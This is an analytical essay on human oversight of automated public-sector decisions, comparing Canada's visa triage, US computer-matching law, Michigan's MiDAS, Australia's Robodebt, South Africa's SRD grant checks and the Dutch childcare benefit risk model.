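Canada therefore allows a computer to make the final decision to approve a visa, but only an officer may refuse one. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) reports that the department had published seven impact assessments by December 2023 and had rated every system at Level II. The Directive lets software decide without direct human involvement at that level, so it does not require an officer to make refusals.

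The rule is still sensible. Applicants don't need protection from a favourable finding, and a security check still follows it. A refusal can separate a family, and the applicant is entitled to reasons for it. Automation bias might lead officers to accept bad refusals if the software recommended them, so the department has removed those recommendations. Michigan, by contrast, automated accusations of unemployment fraud.

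### Privacy and quality checks in the visa system

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment of the visa system with applicants' accounts on Reddit. In the assessment, the department reports that the system uses personal information from several sources. The department also describes access controls, audit trails, tests for bias and a log of overrides, and lists the Office of the Privacy Commissioner among those it consulted. It gives little detail about which facts the model uses or how they affect an applicant's route.

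Much of the supporting material is not public, so outsiders can learn that a bias test exists without learning its result. The form makes this worse because, by Das and colleagues' count, only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. Ticked boxes would give a data protection authority little help in deciding whether the model needs a given piece of information.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model in 2018. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through simple tests, and the reviewers praised its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision trees because it could explain them. The review mainly covered the modelling and said little about how officers decide. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the portal entry for the published documents, the department acknowledges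 that the review predates the Directive and does not cover everything in it.

In the best quality check, IRCC diverts a percentage of the applications that the system would have found eligible and has officers review them in full. If the officers do not know which files were diverted, their decisions give a fair estimate of how often the system approves someone whom an officer would not. The department did not give the percentage or the result.

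The department can use this sample to detect excessive generosity, but not to find out whether the system holds back people who deserved the quick route or whether officers treat them worse as a result. To find that out, it would have to send some applications that the model rated complex to officers who believed they were routine, and compare the outcomes.

### People the model does not favour

This design can disadvantage an applicant even without an automated refusal. The system may leave the application in a slower queue, where an officer may review it with more suspicion.

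On speed, the department responds that automation takes over clerical sorting and leaves officers more time to assess applications. This could benefit people in every queue. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing waiting times for each tier before and after the system was introduced, adjusting for the number of applications.

The posts that Das and colleagues collected are a poor substitute for such figures, though they show why waiting matters. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Another person reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. But people who post on immigration forums are not a random sample of applicants, and only about 5% of the 3,227 posts fell into groups specific to visitor visas. The posts also can't be used to separate the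 effect of the model from that of staff shortages or a surge in applications.

The department's main safeguard against suspicion is to withhold information from officers. Its assessment states that they do not know the sorting rules and do not receive the system's analysis. This is a better defence against automation bias than telling people to resist a score on their screen. It is incomplete, because an officer who has to assess eligibility from scratch can guess that the system probably did not approve the applicant. The diverted sample makes that guess less reliable, but only if it is large enough and looks the same as the rest of the queue.

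For a related system that handles work permits, the department also told officers that the groups do not indicate risk, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). That message is hard to reconcile with its later AI strategy, which Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* summarises as using machine learning to pick out "straightforward, low-risk files" for faster review. An officer who has read both could reasonably conclude that the remaining files are riskier.

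Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's account based on released government files, raises the same worry about officers who know an applicant's tier. The files also show that approval rates differ between tiers. That difference would be expected if the model sorted people well or if the tier influenced the officer, so it does not show whether officers were influenced.

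The visitor visa model learned from officers' past decisions and may reproduce any bias in them. A parliamentary committee found in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking African applicants, which had fallen as low as 27%. That finding does not show that the visitor visa model is biased, but New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reported that no comparable independent review had examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven outcomes. The department says that experts vet the rules for discriminatory effects.

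Canada's immigration department usually tells critics that officers make the final decision on every visitor visa and that the system never refuses applications or recommends refusal. This is a good answer to people who think a computer refused them, but it does not address the complaint that a computer decided how quickly, and how sceptically, an officer would review their applications.

Canadian courts have mostly considered another tool, Chinook, which gathers application details into a spreadsheet. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, a man argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit through Chinook. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer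 had made the decision. The judge considered whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of what technology had assisted it.

In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) interprets recent Federal Court rulings as allowing AI to assist officials but not to replace their judgment. To enforce that limit, a court needs evidence of what the official did. The lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. This gives reason to doubt the review, although an officer could have read the file earlier and entered everything at once.

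The visa triage system is even harder to challenge. Withholding the system's analysis from officers protects them from automation bias, but it also means they cannot mention the analysis in their reasons. An applicant reading those reasons will not learn that the model took the file off the quick route, which may have delayed the decision.

### The American duty to verify a match

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act, the main US federal law on government records about individuals. The 1988 Act covers computerised comparisons of records used to establish or check eligibility for federal benefits, or to recover money paid under them, along with some comparisons of federal payroll and personnel records. State agencies that receive federal records for a covered comparison must also follow it.

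The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* distinguishes classic matching, in which an agency compares whole files to find discrepancies among people already in its records, from front-end verification, in which it checks a person's details when they apply. A mistake in either can do serious harm, but classic matching can put thousands of people under suspicion in one run.

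Before matching begins, the agencies must sign a written agreement that sets out the purpose and legal authority, the records they will compare, the expected results and any estimated savings. It must also cover security, the destruction of records, limits on passing them on, and the procedure for verifying what the match finds. A Data Integrity Board of senior agency officials reviews the agreement. Approval lasts for up to 18 months and may be extended by one year. The agreement therefore serves some of the same purposes as a European impact assessment, and because it expires, officials must at least look at the programme again.

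For people whose records conflict, the most important duty is that an agency may not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person a notice of its findings, and allowed time to contest them. The time limit is the one set by the benefit programme or, if it has none, 30 days. There is an exception for threats to public health or safety. SSA (1997) instructed Social Security Administration staff to follow the same basic rule by verifying all data from the match and giving advance notice of any adverse action.

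The Act is unusually specific about verification. When income or assets are at issue, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and when they had it. Checking the dates would resolve the discrepancy in the earlier example, where two income records cover different months.

The duty protects people against wrong records better than a general call for human involvement does, because it requires new evidence. But it is narrow, since an agency can confirm a person's income correctly and still apply the benefit rule harshly or miss a hardship that the law allows it to consider.

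A Data Integrity Board can waive independent verification if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits that the source agency itself paid under a federal programme, and the board has a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate. An agency's record of its own pension payments might qualify, but an employer's wage report would not. The person still has a right to notice and time to respond after a waiver, which is important because an accurate payment record can be attached to the wrong person.

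The law exempts many matches, including matches of tax information for tax administration, so this rule does not cover the American tax agency, much as the Directive does not cover Canada's. The text published by the Department of Justice also exempts matches for foreign counterintelligence and background checks for security clearances. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* treats these exclusions as part of the law's basic design, along with due process before a person loses a benefit. Someone flagged by an excluded match may have rights under other laws, but not this right to independent verification.

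### Human review under M-25-21

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists seven practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight.

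Agencies must also offer remedies or appeals. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, which discusses health care, describes this as timely human review for people harmed by a high-impact AI decision, through a process that avoids unnecessary burdens. This protects someone living on a benefit much less than the 1988 rule does, because the appeal may come after the money has stopped, whereas the 1988 rule requires verification before that happens.

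Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed the practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them but must make the waiver public. OMB requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. Testing and monitoring could show whether human oversight catches errors, but the memorandum does not specify how many errors oversight must catch. It also binds only federal agencies, while states run many of the benefit programmes.

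### SAVE and the limits of the verification rule

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a federal service that benefit agencies have long used to check individual applicants' immigration status and citizenship. If its first, automated search cannot confirm someone's status, immigration staff can search further. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which runs SAVE, connected it to Social Security records and let states search by Social Security number and upload voter lists in bulk. These changes turned a service built mainly for front-end checks on applicants into a tool for classic matching on whole populations.

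The 1988 Act fits the old use, checking benefit applicants, much better than the new one, checking voter rolls. A food benefit is a federal benefit, so the Act requires verification when a covered match suggests that an applicant is ineligible. Voter registration is not such a benefit, so the Act's wording does not appear to require independent verification before a state cancels a registration based on a comparison with SAVE, although election law imposes its own duties. M-25-21 probably adds little, because comparing records under fixed rules is unlikely to count as AI.

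This gap matters because a person's citizenship can change. An immigrant may get a Social Security number, later become a citizen, and never tell the Social Security Administration, leaving its record out of date. Checking the same number against the same database again would return the same wrong answer. Independent verification would mean checking another source, such as the naturalisation file or a passport record.

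This example uses invented figures, not estimates of SAVE's accuracy, to show the effect of that step. In this example, a state has five million registered voters, 500 of whom are not citizens. The match flags all 500, along with one citizen in a thousand, or about 5,000 people, so about 9% of its flags are correct. If the state writes to everyone flagged and one citizen in five misses the deadline to reply, 1,000 citizens lose their registration. If officials first check naturalisation and passport records and clear 95% of the flagged citizens, 250 citizens get a letter and about 50 lose their registration.

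The letter notifies voters but leaves them to do the verification. People who have moved, are ill or cannot find an old certificate are more likely to miss the deadline, and failing to reply is not evidence that someone is not a citizen. Checking government records first would spare most of these people, though officials would have to open more immigration files. The larger intrusion would remain, because the state would already have sent the details of five million people to Homeland Security to look for 500.

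## Benefit systems without staff checks: Michigan, Australia and South Africa

Agencies in Michigan, Australia and South Africa have refused benefits or demanded repayment based on record comparisons, often without an official checking the facts first. Michigan and Australia used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a quarter or a year. South Africa looked at the money entering people's bank accounts. All three programmes did great damage. But some of the worst errors were in rules that staff would also have had to apply, so the programmes support the case for human review of automated decisions less strongly than people often claim.

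### How averaging creates earnings

Suppose a woman earns 6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims unemployment benefit for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer reports only the quarterly total to the state. If the benefit agency divides that total by 13, she seems to have earned about 462 every week, including the weeks when she had no job.

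| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per week | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 in total |
| Averaged earnings per week | 462 | 462 | 6,000 in total |
| Earnings she seems to have hidden while on benefit | – | 462 per week | 3,231 in total |

Every record in this example is correct, but dividing the quarterly total evenly across the weeks creates an error because the total doesn't show when the money was earned. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every week, but such people seldom claim unemployment benefit. It fails most often for people who move in and out of work, who make up much of the benefit rolls. It also obscures real under-reporting, because 2,000 earned secretly in two benefit weeks would look like about 154 in each of 13 weeks.

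In the agency's data, the woman looks the same as someone who worked all quarter and concealed it. An official needs payslips or a weekly breakdown from the employer to tell them apart, which is the kind of independent evidence that the 1988 US law on computer matching requires.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency had reason to look harder for overpayments because it had owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010 and the state's auditor had found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency laid off many of its staff as the software took over their work, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*.

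A fraud finding could ruin a claimant, who had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the claimants, describes a disabled veteran who had received $8,946 in benefits and then faced another $43,846 in penalties. The agency reviewed claims from as early as 2007 and sent its findings to out-of-date addresses. People who missed the 30-day appeal deadline lost the chance to argue their case, even if the letter never reached them.

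Few people appealed. Appeals, the ordinary way to correct a mistake, resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings that the agency made between October 2013 and August 2015, or about one in 14. Another 62,784 went unchallenged.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a belated staff review of the unappealed findings. The last column below is calculated from the agency's percentages.

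| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which Carr says was meant to cover resulting losses such as foreclosed homes.

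Most accounts of MiDAS give a different figure, 93%. It dates from December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the state had re-examined some of 53,633 flagged cases and found the system wrong in 93% of them. The computer had probably decided these cases alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016 and left the cases with staff involvement until the following year.

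Kohl and Carr both present 93% as the error rate of the whole system. At that rate, the agency would have reversed about 58,400 of the 62,784 findings, some 14,000 more than it did. The early batch seems to have been unusually bad even for cases that the computer decided alone. If it made up about half of those 40,195 cases, the agency must have reversed fewer than 80% of the rest to reach 85% overall.

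### Did Michigan's investigators help?

The rate of bad findings was 85% in cases the program settled by itself and 44% in those it referred to investigators. This difference doesn't show that the investigators reduced errors, because cases were not assigned at random. If the program tended to refer cases with better evidence, the investigators could have approved every one of them and the rate could still have been 44%.

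The 2017 review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the comparison also omits every case that an investigator cleared. An override rate can't be calculated from the published figures without those cases, in which investigators may have prevented wrongful penalties.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in cases mattered, and that the investigators probably received stronger ones to begin with. About 12,650 of their findings survived the 2017 review. If 85% of the cases they received had been unsound, as with the program, and they had never cleared a sound one, those findings would be the sound 15% of roughly 84,000 referrals. The investigators would then have had to clear about 62,000 cases to end up with 22,589 findings. This is hard to believe, because the system flagged only 53,633 cases altogether, by Michigan Public's count.

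A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money, because fraud requires an intention to deceive as well as an overpayment. The agency said in its August statement that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

The agency's interim figures from May complicate that explanation. By then, staff had re-examined 14,454 of the roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter. Only 5% were cases where the agency decided there had been no overpayment. Both statements may be accurate, since the August one also covers the much larger number of cases that the computer decided alone, and most of those could have depended on intent.

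It is also unclear how many of the people in the averaging cases owed money. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often didn't do. Some of the claimants may have worked while on benefit, but the agency could no longer prove it. The 44% is therefore the share of investigators' fraud findings that the agency could not support afterwards, not a false positive rate.

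The reasons for the reversals are more useful than the comparison between 85% and 44%. Averaging accounts for about 4,950 reversals, or a third of all the cases with staff involvement that the agency had re-examined by May. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13%. Averaging was the agency's own method for establishing that someone had worked, so an investigator who followed it carefully would have reached the same bad finding as the software.

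Other errors were easier for a person to catch. In 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and obtained information the agency had lacked. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision, but nobody had considered it.

In Michigan, staff involvement failed to prevent nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. The data are consistent with investigators having prevented many others or hardly any. The case for verification is stronger, because a weekly wage record or a conversation with the claimant could have settled many of the disputed cases. Michigan moved in that direction in August 2015, when it stopped automated fraud findings and had trained staff decide every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

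That did not make the agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. This figure can't be compared with the 44% because it covers all kinds of cases and the people who appeal are not typical. The agency said that hearings often bring out facts it had not previously received, which is also a reason to ask for them earlier. The US Department of Labor has since issued guidance that, as Kohl describes it, prevents states from letting such systems make determinations without human review.

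### How Robodebt moved the checking to claimants

Australia's averaging scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, reached far more people. It had several official names between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) used it to find overpayments by comparing the earnings people reported while on benefit with their wages in tax records.

Australia had long compared these records, but officials used to investigate mismatches themselves. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the later public inquiry's report, describes about 20,000 manual reviews a year. Officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from employers. According to an extract published by Self-Employed Australia, under Robodebt DHS treated the tax data as its primary source on earnings and could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor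 the recipient had confirmed the data.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the process worked:

1. DHS took the person's wages for a whole tax year from tax office records.
2. It divided them equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
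5. If the person could not prove it, DHS demanded repayment.

This is the same mistake as in the quarterly example, but people are more likely to start a job, lose it or change their hours over a full year. A student who earned 13,000 in half the year and claimed benefit in the other half would seem to have hidden 500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit.

By inviting claimants to respond, DHS gave them the job compliance officers had done before, without the officers' powers. An officer could require an employer to hand over wage records, but a former casual worker had to find old payslips or persuade a past employer to help, for work as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. If the worker failed, DHS could treat the average as though it were evidence.

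By late 2016 DHS was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. Officers had previously reviewed about that many in a year. The department would have needed some 50 times its former capacity to check every notice as before, so the savings depended on not checking them all.

DHS deducted repayments from current benefits, sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and could take their tax refunds. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government wrongly recovered a smaller sum, more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

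### The legal advice and the failed outside check

More compliance staff could have caught many wrong debts, but income averaging would still have been unlawful. Australian social security law ties entitlement to a person's income in particular fortnights, and DHS had no power to replace that income with an average, whether a computer or an official calculated it.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that using averaging to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security legislation. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 left out both the averaging and the legal obstacle.

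The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of government agencies, had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. At a meeting that January, officials did not mention the 2014 advice. When they did supply it, they wrongly said it concerned a different plan, and attached new advice that a royal commission later found was incorrect and influenced by pressure on its author. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. DHS, which had paused the scheme in January to fix practical problems, then restarted it.

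The Ombudsman's investigation was also a form of human review, by people with far more authority than a benefit officer. It failed partly because the investigators relied on facts supplied by the organisations they were investigating.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November. In 2020 it settled a class action and, according to Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024), reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The prime minister apologised that June.

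In July 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found that the scheme had broken the income rules in the Social Security Act, frequently produced inaccurate results and caused recipients and their families suffering. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not recommend prosecuting anyone because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

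### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services and a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also said that agencies that automate decisions should provide a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

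Some of the less prominent recommendations address the failures more directly. The government should get legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefit agency. Budget proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. Departments should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. The benefit agency should not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to.

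The list does not expressly require an official to verify income before the agency issues a debt. Its closest item is that staff should consider each person's circumstances before they begin recovery. This gap is surprising, given how much the loss of the old manual checks contributed to the harm. Publishing the algorithm would at least have let outsiders discover the division by 26, which a diligent officer might have taken for granted.

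Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, reports that the government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The count of 57 probably includes an unnumbered final item on the commission's list, which would have made it harder to keep Cabinet documents secret.

Australia will also require more openness about automated decisions from 10 December 2026, under a 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act. The duty covers government agencies and private organisations, according to the law firm MinterEllison. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, used its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) to consult on how to apply the duty.

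The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. Gregor, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Decision Making*, list what the organisation's privacy policy must then disclose:

- the kinds of personal information that the program uses
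- the kinds of decisions that the program makes alone
- the kinds of decisions that the program substantially helps to make

An agency cannot avoid this duty just by adding an official at the end of the process, though it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way. The duty also covers new decisions that use old data, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This matters for benefit agencies because they may hold a person's records for years.

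Even so, the duty would have done little for someone who received a Robodebt notice. DHS would have had to disclose that a program used wage and benefit records to make or support decisions about overpayments, but not that the program averaged a year's wages, which people needed to know in order to object. The duty also gives no one a right to human review. The government has indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about how significant automated decisions are made, and for privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities. Both belong to a further round of reform, and Gregor and colleagues were still waiting for the details in December 2025.

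### The South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and has kept extending it. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looks for each applicant in the population, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid databases. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money entered the account that month, and refuses the grant if the total is more than R624.

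Averaging assigns the right amount of income to the wrong dates. South Africa's bank check can use the correct dates and amounts but still misclassify what the money was for. A man whose sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother fails the test. If a woman receives R650 and passes it to her husband for the household's food, the same money may count against both of them. A bank total doesn't show these circumstances, so an official would have to ask about them.

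The databases are also out of date. A research unit reported in October 2021 that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Because so many people move in and out of work, it estimated that SASSA might be wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate is rough and predates the current rules. However, the government did not seriously defend the databases' accuracy in court, and Twala (2025) records in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable.

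New rules in April 2022 made applications online-only and let the bank result override the databases. Applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop in successful applicants to the updated digital application process.

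The figures support only part of that account. SASSA approved about 69% of applications both before and after the change, so approvals halved because the number of applications halved. This points to the online-only rule, or to people giving up under stricter criteria, more than to a higher rejection rate from the automated checks. The checks may still have produced wrong results for millions of people in both months. By March 2023, SASSA was approving about 8.3 million of 14 million applications, or 59%.

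### A tribunal that could not hear new facts

Refused applicants could appeal to an independent tribunal whose members the minister appointed, so the system did include people. But the rules barred appellants from submitting evidence they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the online form had no place for extra documents. The man with the R700 deposit therefore could not show the tribunal his sister's message.

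At a later court hearing, the organisations challenging the rules said 99% of appeals failed and the databases had a 33% error rate, according to Roberts (2026). The failure rate is weak evidence that the refusals were right, because the tribunal had the same information as the software, so it was bound to agree with it most of the time. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

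The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. The main orders on how SASSA assesses applications were these:

- People must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
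- The rules allowing database checks and bank verification are unconstitutional and invalid.
- People may present new evidence when they appeal.

The judge also found the grant and the income limit too low, and ordered the government to produce a plan to raise them. The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste, and upheld the screening questions that ask applicants where they get their money. The judge objected to the bank check because it was fully automated and took no account of why a deposit was made, and concluded that the government had kept using both checks to limit the number of people it had to pay.

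The organisations had proposed a milder alternative, in which SASSA would ignore the bank check's results until it was fixed and report within six months on how it would fix it. The court struck down both checks, which leaves SASSA to rely on the applicant's own declaration and answers. This protects eligible people from false refusals but makes it easier for ineligible people to get paid. The National Treasury argued that bank verification was the most reliable proof of income available and that, without it, the grant would in effect go to everyone.

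Human review of every application would be expensive. In March 2023 SASSA turned down about 5.7 million applications. Spending only ten minutes on each refusal would take 950,000 hours, or a month's work for about 6,000 people. SASSA could reduce this work by disregarding one-off deposits and asking applicants about other deposits before refusing them. The questions would be intrusive, but probably no more so than checking applicants' bank accounts.

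Judge Twala decided the case on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. Data protection law could have supported some of the same conclusions. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) connects the lack of human review to South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act. The judgment comes close to a data protection principle on outdated records. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details up to date in its databases. The judge called this absurd and held that the government had to maintain its own records.

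The government appealed. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury objects in its court papers that the judge treated the grant as a general programme against poverty and expected the state to budget for around 18 million people. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government put the cost of expanding the grant as ordered at up to R139 billion a year. That figure covers the whole order, including higher payments to more people, so it gives little indication of what more accurate checks would cost. The judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks do enough to help them.

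The court had still not ruled when the government briefed Parliament on 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. Its plan for a permanent replacement is delayed until the court rules.

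## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal: human review of high-risk applications

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the childcare benefit applications that a risk model selected, often asked parents for evidence, and made the decisions themselves. The tax administration still treated thousands of parents as fraudsters without good grounds, or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified. The case is therefore a more direct test of human review than Robodebt, where officials often checked nothing.

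Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. The benefits division of the tax administration pays it in advance, usually before checking the application, and recovers any overpayment later. From 2011, politicians wanted more done to combat fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

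### How the model chose files

From April 2013 to November 2019, the division ran its risk classification model every month, just before paying childcare and rent benefits. The steps below come from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the division's use of nationality data.

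1. Staff gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators. They included the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was Dutch.
3. It gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score.
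4. The division passed the highest-scoring applications to staff for a manual check.

The model used its indicators in combination. The junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) gave parliament the example of two people registered at one address. They might be a lone parent and a child, or two adults without children, who would seldom have reason to claim, so the model combined that indicator with the number of children at the address. It used only correlations, and its weights shifted as staff added new examples, so the ministry could not say afterwards how much any one indicator had contributed to the scores. Being non-Dutch was never enough by itself to put an application at the top of the ranking, but it raised the chance of a check when other indicators were present.

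The number of files staff received is unclear. The data protection authority's report gives a figure of 100 a month, but also cites the division's statement that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. The division's later figures work out to about 360 childcare reviews a month.

### What reviewers saw and what they did

Reviewers did not know why the model had picked a file. According to a 2022 government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, they received only the applicant's citizen service number, which gave them no basis for treating people differently. But reviewers needed that number to open the benefit file, which could show much more than the number itself. In the parliamentary questions and answers *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Azarkan and Van Rij, 2022), the government confirmed that reviewers could see an applicant's second nationality but denied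 that they had selected people on that basis.

As in Canada's visa system, withholding the score from reviewers kept them from simply deferring to it. But most of the cases the Dutch reviewers handled were suspect ones, which the computer system logged as "high risk". The reviewers also could not test the suspicion, because nobody had explained it to them. If the distance to the childcare centre had raised a mother's score, one question about where she worked might have resolved the suspicion. Instead, the reviewer decided what to ask for without knowing the reason, and could request a few documents or complete evidence for a longer period.

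The benefits agency later counted the outcomes of these reviews from 2014 to 2019 in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The table gives its figures for childcare benefit.

| Outcome of the review | Reviews | Share of 26,054 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
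| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

In 37% of cases, these reviewers left the benefit unchanged or raised it. If a high score is treated as a prediction that the parent was claiming too much, the reviewers disagreed with the model in all of those cases. An agency could have presented that override rate as proof of meaningful human involvement.

The other 63% are harder to judge. Staff sent a letter asking for evidence in 18,306 of the reviews, and the parent did not reply in 7,946 of them (43%). In about two-thirds of the decisions to stop a benefit, staff had sent a letter but no reminder. As with letters to flagged voters, not replying is weak evidence that someone is ineligible, and one reminder would have been an easy way to find out more.

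The average award was €9,971 before review, and reviews cut it by an average of €4,488. The agency settled the final amounts almost 18 months later on average, and they were €1,021 higher than the reviewed amounts. This suggests that some cuts were too large, although a family's hours or income could also have changed in the meantime. Parents objected after only 1,619 reviews, so objections could have corrected at most a tenth of the decisions to stop or lower a benefit.

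The procedure had one real safeguard. When the model flagged a change to an existing award, the agency kept paying the old amount until the review was over, but parents making a new application had to wait for their money.

### How a small shortfall became a large debt

Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, the benefits division applied the rules so strictly that a reviewer could reject the whole claim after finding a document missing or a small part of the parent's contribution unpaid. The division then stopped the benefit, demanded the money back, or both. A parent with the average award who was €100 short on her contribution could owe nearly €10,000.

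The reviewer had asked for evidence, read it and correctly found that €100 was missing, so more careful checking would not have helped her. The division went wrong in what it did with that finding, much as the error in Michigan was in the averaging method.

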